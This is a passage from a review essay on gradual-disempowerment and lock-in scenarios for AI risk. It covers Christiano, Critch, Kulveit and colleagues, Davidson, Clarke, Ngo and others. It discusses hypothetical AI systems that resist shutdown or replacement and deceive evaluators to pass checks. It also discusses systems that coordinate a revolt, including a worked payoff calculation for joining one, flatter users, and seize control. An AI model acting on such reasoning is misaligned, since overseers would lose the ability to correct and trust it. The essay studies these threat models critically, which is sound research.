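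The defence works only for details that are interchangeable. Critch shows that these include the order in which jobs disappear, the currency the companies use, and how banks and regulators behave before they fall behind. He also varies the speed, and in version 1d software organisations trading in a new digital currency transform the economy within about a year. This version includes a timetable in days, a programme of free solar-powered houses, and free yachts for homeowners who might otherwise call for regulation. It also includes armed drones visiting heads of state, which brings it close to a takeover story.

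Other parts of the story stay fixed, and it fails without them. Slow companies have to lose enough ground for it to matter, and automated companies have to be able to supply one another without people. Governments also have to fall behind. Critch says it doesn't matter how or when this happens, but it matters very much whether it does. In Version 1c, governments fall behind because countries undercut one another's rules. One later reviewer, who admired the post, doubted the pressure would be so strong, because big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can rebel.

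The remaining fixed part is the companies' aim. Critch writes that each company could loosely be said to maximise production, but that its true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" which training has tuned for productive business. Version 1d repeats this almost word for word. Critch varies who leads, but he never explains who chose the aim.

### Where do an aligned company's profits go?

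Christiano pressed this point in the comments. He argued that an aligned company would also automate completely, trade with other automated companies and produce about as efficiently as possible, so both the good future and the bad one would include automation and competition. He asked when an aligned company would start using its resources against its shareholders' interests, and why an aligned chief executive wouldn't tell the board what was happening. He also asked why, if factories were still getting electricity while people ran out of food and oxygen, AI systems that worked for people wouldn't put the same effort into providing those.

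Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, similarly thought the management assistants weren't aligned with their owners, which is the ordinary alignment problem.

Critch answered that he thinks of alignment as a matter of degree. In his picture, the automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly, which keeps it close to what the board wants. Then the board notices that the meetings slow the company down, and tells the AI to make more decisions without meeting. The AI may warn that its decisions will drift from the board's wishes, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law. Critch called this a bargaining failure, and conceded that he should have used that term more often in the story.

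Christiano replied that a system is a central example of misalignment if it keeps its board happy while drifting further from what the board really wants. An agent that would return your property only if you checked on it every day is misaligned, even if you cancelled the checks yourself.

Christiano has the stronger argument here. Skipping a meeting is dangerous only if the chief executive would act differently when nobody asks. With a trustworthy chief executive, the board could meet once a year and lose very little. Critch's check-ins therefore explain why people would deploy an AI system they only half trust, which is what the story most needed. They don't show that the same disaster would follow if people could trust the system fully.

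Critch also tried to show how whole societies could drift away from human values. Suppose cultures A and B both want to preserve human values, but a subculture within A cares only about efficient business. This subculture makes A more productive, A gains on B, and B responds by letting a similar subculture grow. Each step is too small for leaders to meet about it. Christiano asked why people who value only power would outcompete people who value human flourishing and also invest for the future. Critch answered that the production-maximising parts of the two cultures would cooperate easily with each other, drawing on Wei Dai's suggestion that groups with uniform values coordinate better than groups with mixed ones.

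Christiano tested this using the example of widget makers in the United States and China. An American company that gives its know-how to Chinese competitors earns less than one that sells it, so competition would eliminate the company that gives it away. Critch replied that two monopolies might still agree to charge each other less if both gained. But companies run for the benefit of human owners could make the same deal, so it doesn't explain why the production-maximisers would win. Critch planned to collect the main confusions into a new post. He and Christiano agreed to leave readers to think through at least one disagreement, about how much unreliability delays the deployment of AI.

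### The price of caution

Much of this dispute is about how far a careful owner falls behind a reckless one. In Christiano's example, people save 99 percent of their income on average, while one owner saves 95 percent and spends the rest on things people value. He estimated that this owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

The result is sensitive to how far a careful group's growth lags behind the economy's. Suppose the group's wealth grows more slowly than the economy, by a fraction *h* of the economy's growth rate. When the economy has grown by a factor *G*, the group's share is *G*⁻ʰ times its original size. If growth is proportional to saving, *h* in Christiano's example is 1 − 95/99, or about 0.04, and the share falls to about 69 percent of its original size, a smaller loss than he estimated.

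| Shortfall in growth rate (*h*) | Share left after 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|
| 4% | 69% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 1% |

Christiano expects a figure near the top of the table, because keeping people safe and comfortable would take only a small fraction of such a rich economy's output. Critch agreed that supporting humans would cost very little in the long run, but thought it would cost more early on, when companies that wait for human decisions compete with companies that don't. A company whose board takes a week over decisions that its rivals make in seconds could end up near the bottom of the table. Neither estimated the cost of waiting, which would depend on how much supervision the AI needed.

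A group can also lose most of its share without becoming poor. Even the group in the last row ends up a hundred times as rich as it began, since it holds 1 percent of its old share in an economy 10,000 times as large. But it is in danger if the others use their greater power to take what it has. Christiano thought this kind of competition would most obviously do harm through war or insecure property rights, and he wanted the story to discuss the treaties people would try to make.

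The researcher Carl Shulman thought those treaties were within reach. A handful of states control much of the world economy, and they already regulate companies and invade small countries over matters much less serious than human extinction. He expected those governments to act, as they have to avoid nuclear war, if AI advisers honestly warned them that they were all about to die. Critch saw at least a 10 percent chance that two or more cultures would progressively give up control of their technology this century, causing human extinction. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at around 3 percent at most. Shulman allowed that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He found Critch's version, with its competing corporate boards, very hard to believe unless the AI systems were badly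 misaligned.

Rohin Shah, who summarised Christiano's and Critch's stories for his newsletter, thought that each needed a failure of alignment and a failure of coordination, and that neither would be very plausible if people fixed either one. This seems right. Unlike Christiano's story, Critch's gives people a reason to keep handing over control (Clarke had also described a collective action problem in 2020), but both stories rely on misaligned AI.

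### Societies that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the most ambitious later attempt, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from companies to culture and the state. They try to show that people could lose control even if every AI system did the job it was given.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that large institutions serve people reasonably well at present. One reason is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Another is that institutions depend on human work and thought, so they can't neglect people too badly without harming themselves. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is the main reason, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

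People have economic influence because they earn and spend. Consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of GDP in the United States, and by the paper's figures workers have received about 60 percent of GDP for more than a century. If AI does the work, by default this money stops going to workers. Companies adopt AI because their competitors do, as in Critch's story, and also because the rules favour it. An employer has to pay a minimum wage, social security contributions and the cost of safety standards for a person, but hardly anything comparable for an AI system. The paper adds that even before AI can do a kind of work, people who expect it to take over stop training for that work, and companies stop paying for the training. Human workers then become scarcer and less skilled, which makes AI look like an even better choice.

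For culture, the paper draws on theories of cultural evolution, in which ideas and customs compete to spread. The damage from a harmful custom used to be limited because a custom that ruined its followers died out with them. AI systems could remove this limit by making and spreading ideas without human hosts. People would understandably accept this, because an AI companion offers endless patience and affection. Opting out would also become harder as more of social life passes through AI, much as it is hard to go to court without a lawyer.

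The paper's example of a pattern spreading through machines is Sydney, the volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in a model from another company. This shows that AI training can preserve a pattern nobody designed. But people spread this one because they found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that culture can continue without them.

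States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government that mistreats its citizens too badly risks losing revenue, and its police may refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-powered state with today's rentier states, which live on income such as oil money and so have less need to listen to taxpayers. AI could provide the revenue, the administration and an obedient security force. Governments would want AI because rival states have it, it is efficient, and AI officials don't take bribes or build their own power bases.

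Other writers describe a similar pressure on individuals. In *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), people hand more decisions to AI as it gets smarter, until deciding for themselves would only make their lives worse. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, suggests that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems acting alone. If so, a worried employee would first feel pressure from a colleague who uses AI and gets more done.

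According to the paper, the main reason nobody stops the process is that each fix relies more on an institution that is also in trouble. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People then have money, but they depend on a state that no longer needs them. If the state restricts harmful AI content to protect culture, it gains more power over what citizens see and believe. If voters get more power to restrain the state, whoever influences voters gains power too. Companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

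This improves on the "millions of optimizers" of the 2019 post because it identifies who gains from each step and how one institution's weakness spreads to others. However, its best historical evidence comes from oil states, which are a milder case because most citizens have little influence but the human rulers still have plenty.

### Who would let it happen?

That gap is central to the most detailed criticism, Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that the convincing versions of the story either need misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding all the power. If human labour becomes worthless, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and can have their AI systems invest it for them. If AIs earned wages, competition from endless new copies could push those wages down to the cost of running the computers, and governments could tax whatever was left. Most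 people might lose their influence, but owners of capital would keep theirs.

Davidson also asked how the people at the top, by which he means the few dozen who run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states, could lose control. He argued that if alignment works, each of them can ask a truthful and extremely capable AI adviser where current policies will lead. They would learn that they are heading for a catastrophe, and there are few enough of them to make a deal to avoid it. He wrote that the paper isn't "sufficiently concrete" about how such a small group could lose its power. Christiano and Shulman had made largely the same objection to Critch four years earlier.

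Kulveit replied that formal power can become empty. The British state still collects taxes in the name of the King, who has practically no say in how it spends them. Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to serve the institution, and thinks the people nominally in charge of institutions are often more like the institutions' servants. If the AI systems obeyed the president personally, the country would be a dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would fight that. If the systems obeyed the state as a whole, the humans would end up signing whatever was put in front of them.

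Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. Another commenter objected that the English monarchy was a poor example of power lost through slow, subtle drift. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, James II was overthrown, and later kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to the others. On this reading, the monarchy's history still shows that an office can keep its name and lose its power, but it doesn't show that this happens without anyone noticing.

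Kulveit argued that property owners would depend more heavily on the state to protect what they own. Davidson pointed out that they already depend on it completely. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, whereas someone whose labour is worthless has nothing to fall back on. A single confiscation would therefore do permanent damage. This makes owners less secure than Davidson's argument suggests, although someone would still have to confiscate their property.

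Ryan Greenblatt made much the same case as Davidson in the comments on the paper. One of its authors granted that this was an obvious objection the paper didn't directly address, and that solving alignment might be enough, depending on how hard it is to coordinate. If coordination is hard, people might walk into the trap "with eyes wide open". This author imagined a government that uses an AI system slightly more capable than humans. Some officials want it to care about world peace, others want it to put the nation first, and rival factions keep editing its muddled instructions. The system never manages to arrange global cooperation, and it ends up working for the growth of one power structure while everybody else permanently loses influence.

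Another co-author thought that leaders wouldn't have time to ask for advice, because once AI systems can simulate a human meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits days for the real meeting would not survive. Greenblatt didn't object to letting aligned AI make the decisions. He cared about who gets to spend the profits. He suspected that they disagreed about whether caution sets a group back once or slows its growth permanently. In terms of the earlier calculation, a group that is set back once, say by losing a fifth of its share, keeps the other four-fifths however much the economy grows, while the share of a group with permanently slower growth keeps shrinking.

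### A critic writes the missing story

One reader of the paper asked for a caricature in which each step felt plausible and AI systems ended up in control instead of shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. The reader couldn't see how the shareholders would lose their purchasing power, or why no politician would win an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues of AI gods. One author agreed that the paper hadn't said enough about how gradual disempowerment relates to takeover. The reader had assumed that AIs wouldn't gain strong legal rights early on, and this author expected that assumption to fail first.

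Davidson eventually wrote a story close to the one this reader wanted, to try to make the best case for a view he doubted. The story has about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of smaller companies that adapt AI for particular markets. The AI systems aren't trying to seize power, but they aren't well aligned either. To compete at all, people have to use AI that does a little of what they want and otherwise pursues aims that are worthless to humans.

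People then adjust their beliefs to suit what they are doing. They come to think that an AI has a right to make paperclips if it likes, that AI deserves to inherit the world, or that nobody should worry about what happens in twenty years. They prefer AI products that flatter them and play down the danger, so companies sell those. A minority still want the truth and can buy products that provide it, but others treat their warnings as insults. The people who see the problem most clearly are the least willing to start AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks.

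In this story, governments fail to agree partly because they can't check each other's AI systems. One country's AI would have to inspect all the training data and code behind the other's, and the other country won't allow this because the inspecting AI might pass on its secrets. Leaders also have weaker personal reasons to stop what is happening, because nobody has to die. By the end, AI systems keep more than 99 percent of what they produce and use it for their own purposes.

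This is the fullest explanation so far of why people keep handing over control. They can see the evidence, but their incomes, friendships and self-respect depend on interpreting it differently. Davidson found the story more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. He doubts that culture would change so much when the older generation no longer dies off, and he expects fewer people to hold power, which would make agreement easier. Millions of AI researchers might also fix the partial misalignment while the drift continued.

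Davidson tried a version in which researchers have also solved alignment. Companies could make truthful AI but choose not to, because it criticises their products and their customers' opinions. Eventually even the companies' owners have no honest adviser left. He called this coherent but guessed that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite solved alignment are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He pointed out that AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its claims, that this honesty might well carry over to other subjects, and that companies could use truthful models internally.

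### Would people really go quietly?

Jedlička (2026) makes a different, sociological criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* He examines Kulveit's paper and a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses. He finds that neither describes in enough detail how societies behave. In these scenarios, he argues, feedback always makes things worse, and people slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He would expect people to interpret what was happening, organise and fight back.

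Jedlička's examples of resistance to technology begin with the Luddites, who broke power looms in England in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers demanded rules on AI during their 2023 strike, and other opponents have gone on hunger strike or tried to poison training data. He notes that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were. He also doubts that control would be lost everywhere at once, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions.

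Kulveit and colleagues do address resistance, saying that AI surveillance and policing could predict unrest and shut it down, and that rivals would displace anyone who held back. But Jedlička is right that they treat open conflict only briefly, and a long struggle over automation would be a very different story from a quiet decline. His historical cases support him less well, since the power looms stayed and he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

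His most useful idea runs counter to his main argument. He expects a bloc of "AI loyalists" to form among people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry: its employees, its suppliers and the companies that run its infrastructure. They would have money, votes and a strong interest in further growth. Critch's version 1c depends on such people, because they are why a shutdown would mean civil war. A loyalist bloc would also explain how the handover in a gradual story could continue despite loud and sincere opposition.

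Jedlička's alternative is also harder to test than the scenarios he criticises, because it rules out few outcomes. He lists mechanisms that could make events branch, reverse or suddenly change course.

### Attempts at a model

The disagreement about competition and caution seems well suited to a formal model, and researchers have modelled parts of the process. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple economic model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's simulations. In it, the fraction of tasks that only humans can do falls to zero over a fixed period, and wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If this is right, workers would be doing unusually well for much of the time in which they could still object, which helps explain why they might not. But the model only covers wages, and leaves out who controls the companies and what happens when voters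 become angry about the collapse.

Jedlička describes a more abstract model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama (2025), in which AI systems improve themselves until they reach a technological singularity. The model assumes that nothing outside the system interferes except limits on resources, so it leaves out the strikes, laws and treaties that are central to the argument about gradual failure.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the economic part of the story as a flowchart. Capable AI leads to widespread use, which displaces workers, who then can't afford what they need to survive. The flowchart makes the order of events clear enough that a reader can dispute a particular arrow. Davidson would dispute the last one, since owners of capital and people who receive state support would still have an income. But the arrows don't show how strong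 the pressure is, or how much a company or country would lose by resisting it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes dependence on AI from disempowerment. People already delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the objectives, the rules and who is in charge, but choices that are each reasonable could add up to a loss of those means. A model of gradual disempowerment would therefore have to track both how many tasks people hand over and whether they could still overrule the systems doing them. For military AI, where the decisions include when to fire, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for more exploratory research towards a formal framework that would clearly define gradual disempowerment.

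## Why the loss of control cannot be undone

Governments repeal laws, and companies drop software that doesn't work. A story of permanent AI failure has to explain why people couldn't also take back the decisions they had handed to AI systems if their reasons for doing so turned out to be bad. Christiano's 2019 post gives one explanation for a sudden collapse and another for a slow decline, and readers found gaps in both.

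### A shock that people can't recover from

Part II of *What failure looks like* ends with a shock, such as a war, that sets off more automation failures than society can recover from. Frightened people would make the failures worse, and some humans would probably sympathise with the AI systems. The collapse might look like any other breakdown of a complicated society while it was happening, but afterwards people would be living with powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably couldn't get rid of.

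Richard Ngo found this passage vague when he reread the post in about 2020, because it didn't tell him what to expect. In a comment under *What failure looks like*, he complained that Christiano hadn't distinguished between shocks that society can recover from and shocks that it can't. He asked whether AI systems would have to control the military for the damage to be permanent, or whether basic infrastructure would be enough. He also asked how well they would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time. Ngo ended by lowering the probability he gave the scenario.

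His questions are fair, because Christiano describes what an unrecoverable shock would look like afterwards but not how the systems would bring it about. If faulty software blacks out a country, engineers can go to the power stations, run them by hand and replace the software. To make the blackout permanent, the software would need some way to keep the engineers out, or control over something they couldn't do without.

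Christiano had discussed the military question with Carl Shulman a year or so earlier. Shulman thought the post misled people into imagining a catastrophe without robot armies. He argued that AI systems end up controlling the means of coercion whatever the route, and that readers would understand the outcome better if Christiano said so. Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important part of Part II and that he had described the end state badly. But he expected people to lose before any robot army could defeat a united humanity, since there are easier ways to fail than by losing a straightforward war. He also worried that talk of armies would make human unity look like a solution when it would only buy time. So his answer to Ngo's first question would be that AI systems end up with military control, but people could pass the point of no return before then.

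### Would the systems police one another?

Ngo had already raised that problem in 2019. He expected the most influential systems to police each other and strengthen safeguards against catastrophe, because they would have the most to lose from one. He compared them to national leaders: the world might not recover if every leader launched a coup at once, but that doesn't make simultaneous coups likely unless the leaders can make agreements that will still bind them afterwards.

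Wei Dai replied that a catastrophe might be a faster or surer way for a system to gain influence than working within the rules. The system might predict that humans would otherwise organise and take back what they had lost. It might expect to seize human property in the confusion, or to receive more power from people who wanted its help with the emergency. Dai also doubted that the systems would need to coordinate closely. During China's Warlord Era in the early twentieth century, many military commanders became warlords at around the same time without any strong agreement. Dai thought that today's leaders, especially in rich democracies, refrain from coups mostly because they wouldn't gain anything they value more than the power they already have.

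Both arguments can be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose a system's influence is worth 10 to it, a successful revolt would raise this to 30, and a failed one would reduce it to zero. If the system cares only about the average result, it will join a revolt when the chance of success is above one in three. A system whose influence is worth 25 would need a chance above five in six, which is Ngo's point. But if the first system expects people to take back half its influence, staying loyal is worth only 5, and it will join at any chance above one in six. The chance of success also depends on how many others join, so a widespread belief that a revolt is coming could start one.

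Ngo thought the disagreement came down to whether a group of systems that could cause a catastrophe, and benefit from it, could coordinate despite opposition from other systems. He thought this would be difficult if each had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. Dai asked whether AI systems wouldn't eventually reach that level if alignment remained unsolved. Dai added that if they held back from causing a catastrophe only because they expected to end up with nearly everything anyway, the result would be almost as bad.

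Ngo said they probably would reach it, but he was very unsure and mostly doubted that things would go badly in this particular way. He thought the outcome depended on details such as whether attack is easier than defence, how many powerful systems are mostly aligned, and whether influence-seeking systems would gamble. Another reader, niplav, noted that each rebel has a reason to move before the others, but that an early attempt gives people a chance to respond.

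This exchange makes Part II much more concrete than Christiano left it. A reader can ask whether AI systems have country-sized power, whether they expect to lose it, and whether most of their peers would oppose them. But neither Ngo nor Dai estimated any of these things, so we still can't tell which shocks would be recoverable.

### Five ways to get stuck

Part I has no shock. Clarke studied it in 2020, mostly during a summer fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He pointed out that its AI systems don't directly kill everyone, so it describes an existential catastrophe (extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could achieve) only if people can never get back on course. Christiano hadn't made clear why they couldn't. Clarke proposed five mechanisms that could prevent them from doing so, but left open whether the resulting world would be much worse than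 today's or even better.

**Collective action problems.** Whoever gives up a profitable AI system falls behind those who keep theirs, as in Critch's story of competing companies. Clarke's example is software that predicts crime for American police departments and is biased against people of colour. Reported crime and staff costs are easy to measure, but fairness is hard to measure, and nobody knows how to make the software pursue it. A police chief who stopped using the software would probably see reported crime rise, and might damage their career. Rohin Shah wasn't sure this was a good example, because even after careful thought, people might prefer biased software with less crime to biased officers with more crime. Clarke accepted the point, but added that anyone choosing the software should consider whether it would become entrenched and set a precedent for similar systems.

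**Regulatory capture.** People who profit from AI systems will try to weaken any rules that restrict those systems. According to Clarke, Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019, when regulators were trying to introduce new rules.

At first it is unclear whether anything is wrong. People really are better off for a while, and anyone who wants to defend the situation can cite impressive figures. Critics may have only a vague sense that the world isn't as good as it could be. Clarke describes a similar problem with CompStat, a system American police departments use to track crime and officers' activity. In one year, New York's reported crime rate was down 80 percent, but officers said in interviews that the true fall was about 40 percent.

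People could find out about that gap because they could interview officers. Clarke worried that it would be harder to catch AI systems tampering with the figures. Shah replied that people can inspect a machine learning system much more easily than a human brain, so replacing officers one at a time shouldn't make a police force harder to understand, though replacing the entire force with one system might. Clarke agreed that he had been imagining AI replacing entire institutions, and suggested that competition might favour AI organisations with structures unlike any human one. Shah thought that by the time AI systems had replaced whole institutions, it would probably be far too late to do anything about the future.

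**Dependency and deskilling.** Clarke asks what would happen if researchers discovered that using electricity would eventually make humanity's future worse. He expects that some people would look for ways to modify the grid and others would try to discredit the research, but nobody would turn the power off, because that would badly destabilise society and make conflict more likely. With AI, people would also lose the skills they needed to manage without it. If AI systems did most of the work of doctors, lawyers and managers, the schools that train humans for those jobs would probably close to save money.

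**Opposition by the AI systems.** In the mildest form of opposition, the systems keep improving the figures and get better at shaping what people believe and want, so people become less and less likely to notice a problem. A system might also resist being switched off, because that would lower its score. Clarke thinks its methods would depend on how general it was. A police system that had to minimise complaints by the end of the day might offer better protection to people who didn't complain, but it would have no reason to run a long campaign to change public attitudes. A more general system could divide a protest movement, weaken its leaders, or cut the funding for research on AI that pursues goals people can't easily measure. Vanessa Kosoy doubted that developers would stick to limited systems, because long-term planning is valuable to any company, government or army.

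Clarke uses collective action problems, regulatory capture and ambiguity to explain why people would act late, and dependency and opposition to explain why they couldn't recover once they acted. Shah agreed that dependency and opposition were the main reasons to expect lock-in.

### New Zealand

Clarke's closest precedent is the colonisation of New Zealand. The idea came from Daniel Kokotajlo's work on the Spanish conquistadors, but Clarke wanted a case in which people lost influence more gradually. In 1769 the Māori were the only people in New Zealand. By 1872 the British, whose values differed from those of the Māori, had a lot of influence over its future.

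Each Māori tribe had good reasons to sell land for guns and metal tools. Tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars between Māori groups. But the sales made the tribes worse off collectively, because the land allowed more settlers to come and dominate a farming economy. By Clarke's figures, the British bought over 30 percent of the country in 1848 for around 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money, or about three cents a hectare.

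It also wasn't obvious at first that anything was wrong. Most early contact was peaceful, and trade made the Māori richer. Around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing it would bring more settlers. But once the British had established themselves, they broke agreements about how they would use the land they had bought, confiscated more under the New Zealand Settlements Act of 1863, and fought the New Zealand Wars.

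Shah thought the New Zealand case matched the failure he expected surprisingly well. It fits the handover of control, since no single sale gave the country away and each seller got something useful. It fits the AI systems in Part I less well. The settlers had their own plans from the start and an empire behind them, whereas the police system in Part I only works to lower the number of reported crimes. And when British and Māori interests diverged, the settlers used war and confiscation to keep and extend what they had gained. New Zealand is therefore better evidence of what happens when newcomers seek power than of lock-in without power-seeking.

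### What the precedents have in common

Clarke's other two precedents are farming and climate change. Farming may have made the average person's life worse for thousands of years, through epidemics, hard labour and a poorer diet, although researchers disagree about some of the evidence. Farming communities grew larger than their neighbours and displaced them. After a few generations, the farmers could not go back to hunting and gathering, because they had too many people to feed and had probably lost some of the skills.

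With climate change, electricity companies that stop burning fossil fuels lose business to those that continue. Clarke reports that five large oil companies had spent €251 million lobbying the European Union since 2010, and that scientists didn't agree that humans were contributing to the problem until the 1990s.

| Precedent | Why people went along or responded late | Why they couldn't go back |
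|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Competition, lobbying and doubts about the science | Physical changes to the climate |
| Farming | Larger communities displaced smaller ones | Populations too big for foraging, and lost skills |
| New Zealand | Rivalry between tribes and early gains from trade | Broken agreements, confiscation and war |

The middle column has a lot in common with the handover in the AI stories. The last column varies much more, and only farming supports the idea that dependency can be enough to prevent a reversal. Even with farming, people lost an older way of life but still ran the farms and could argue about how to run them.

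The cases show that each mechanism can operate in the real world, but they don't show how often it leads to lock-in, because Clarke chose cases that ended badly. He suggested looking for cases where the mechanisms didn't lead to lock-in. The ozone layer seems a good candidate. Manufacturers of the chemicals that were destroying it had a strong incentive to keep selling them, and scientists argued for years about the danger, but governments agreed in 1987 to phase the chemicals out.

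Clarke calls his historical evidence far from decisive. He thinks that dependency on AI could go further than any of the precedents, because people were still needed at most stages of production after the agricultural and industrial revolutions. This is plausible, but it is an argument about AI that history can't confirm.

### Why not replace the systems?

Ngo found it plausible that AI systems would learn the wrong aims in the ways Christiano described. But in the comments on his own essay, *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* (2021), Ngo asked Christiano why people who depend on AI couldn't keep working on alignment and replace bad systems with better ones later. Ngo guessed that the old systems might not let them.

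Ngo had taken Part I to be about limited systems without plans of their own, but Christiano told him that he had never intended this. The systems in both parts understand the world and can plan. The humans work by trial and error, because they choose among systems whose workings they don't understand. The systems' understanding matters for lock-in because it can let them foresee that people will try to replace them.

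Christiano answered that people can keep working on alignment and keep failing, because the problem may be very hard or they may work on it badly. He could imagine a billion dollars a year going mostly to irrelevant research. But the most important reason he gave was speed. Large investments might not arrive until five or ten years before a singularity (explosive growth that leaves humans unable to follow events), and that might be too late. People might try to replace the systems and fail, or they might never try, because everything looked fine and they could no longer see or affect the real world. Christiano thought that a slow decline could end abruptly if people resisted, though he considered it fairly likely that, if things went wrong, they would be too disorganised to resist.

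Speed alone explains why people might not fix the systems in time, but not why they couldn't fix them afterwards. To explain that, Christiano has to assume that the systems resist replacement or that people can no longer see what is happening.

Ngo's second argument was that people should be able to notice a bad system. Training takes so much feedback that the feedback has to be cheap. When developers decide whether to keep using a system, they can use much better feedback, such as a careful look at its results after a year. A system that has never trained on this better feedback won't have learned to game it. Another participant in the discussion suggested that the better feedback could cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much and still be practical, since developers would need it only once.

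Christiano expected the gap to be much smaller, because developers will look for any training method that produces systems that pass the later checks. He also thought it might not be hard for a system to learn to game those checks. If training already covers tasks lasting from one second to one month, it spans a factor of more than two million in length, and going from a month to two years adds only another factor of 24. Getting systems to do what people really want is a different kind of problem, since nobody can define that cleanly.

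Ngo replied that a misaligned system that passed the later checks would mostly do so by deliberately deceiving people. He found it hard to picture a system that would do this without also deciding to take over the world. Christiano had similarly said that a system that aims to do well in its evaluation has to care about some record of the results, and that in the limit this leads it to maximise its influence, so Part I gradually turns into Part II.

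### Does the problem come down to power-seeking?

A forum commenter called Mau turned this into a general objection to Clarke's list, in a reply to an overview of AI threat models by the researcher Neel Nanda. Mau disagreed with the overview's treatment of "you get what you measure" as separate from the danger of power-seeking AI. A power-seeking system gathers resources and influence and resists being switched off, because these help with almost any goal.

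Nanda compared lock-in to the difficulty of banning social media. Mau thought this was the wrong comparison, since people wouldn't have to give up AI, only improve it. For example, YouTube's recommendation system first maximised clicks, and the company later modified it to learn from human feedback.

Mau then went through Clarke's list and found no mechanism that could plausibly cause an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI without any AI seeking power. Collective action problems and ambiguity are real, but if the AI systems aren't working against people, there is no reason to expect these difficulties to be much worse in hundreds of years than they are now. In regulatory capture, the danger comes from the values of the people who own the AI, so aligning it with its owners wouldn't help. Dependency is harmless in the long run if people can still find and fix faults. The remaining mechanism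 is opposition by the AI systems, which is power-seeking by definition.

Christiano largely agreed, replying that he regards catastrophic versions of "you get what you measure" as a subset or a framing of misaligned power-seeking, which he called "the main way the problem is locked in". Mau later quoted this reply under *What failure looks like*. Christiano saw a lesser problem without power-seeking, in which people miss the chance to use AI for slow and difficult tasks such as improving government. He compared this to the failures of the education system and didn't consider it an existential risk in itself.

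Christiano's reply is a large concession. Part I had seemed to describe a catastrophe that doesn't require any AI to seek power. After the reply, Part I is better read as an account of how people become vulnerable. Power-seeking then explains why they stay vulnerable, so the post still relies in part on the takeover story it had set out to replace.

Mau's argument is weakest on dependency. YouTube could change its recommendation system because it employed engineers who understood it and could compare one version with another. Clarke's deskilling is the loss of such people. If AI systems had designed other AI systems for a generation, there might be nobody left who could tell whether a new version was an improvement. Still, people can relearn skills. That might take decades, but they would have the time if no AI system interfered. Deskilling therefore explains a long delay in regaining control,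 which would become permanent only if something irreversible happened in the meantime.

### Recover completely or lose everything

Shulman had reached a related conclusion in 2019 by a different route. He argued that states in which people have partly lost control are unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI, and would largely reverse things like Facebook's manipulation of users for clicks. If they had lost the power to reverse such things, they would keep losing control until they had almost none over the future.

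He could imagine one exception, in which several centres of power are closely balanced and AI systems take over only some of them before the others solve alignment. In his example, the United States and China lose control to their own AI systems, Japan's AI assistants and robot army remain under human control, and the two kinds of state coexist.

SoerenMind, another commenter, agreed that things would probably end at one extreme or the other, but doubted that fairly well-aligned systems would make recovery so easy. If people ask such a system to solve alignment, it may aim at slightly the wrong thing in that task too. The plan works if people can check the solutions it proposes, but in that case supervising AI was never so difficult in the first place. Shah was more hopeful and somewhat expected even Part I to solve itself, because people will be able to use more capable AI to improve their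 own reasoning.

Christiano told Shulman that the stage he had described in Part I might look quite short to an onlooker, with a robot takeover perhaps about a year after things had gone wrong. He admitted that Part I was misleading in this respect. He had focused on that stage because it contained people's last chances to prevent the disaster.

Shulman's argument is persuasive where people can tell that they have lost something and agree that they want it back. It is less persuasive where people can't agree whether anything is wrong, because they may not ask their AI systems to reverse anything. A halfway state could then last for some time, though it would last forever only if something prevented it from changing.

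### Permanent institutions with loyal machines

Shulman later co-wrote a detailed account of what could do this, *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022). The paper considers a world with artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. It argues that such AI would make it possible to build an institution that pursues almost any fixed set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, but it doesn't claim that this is likely to happen.

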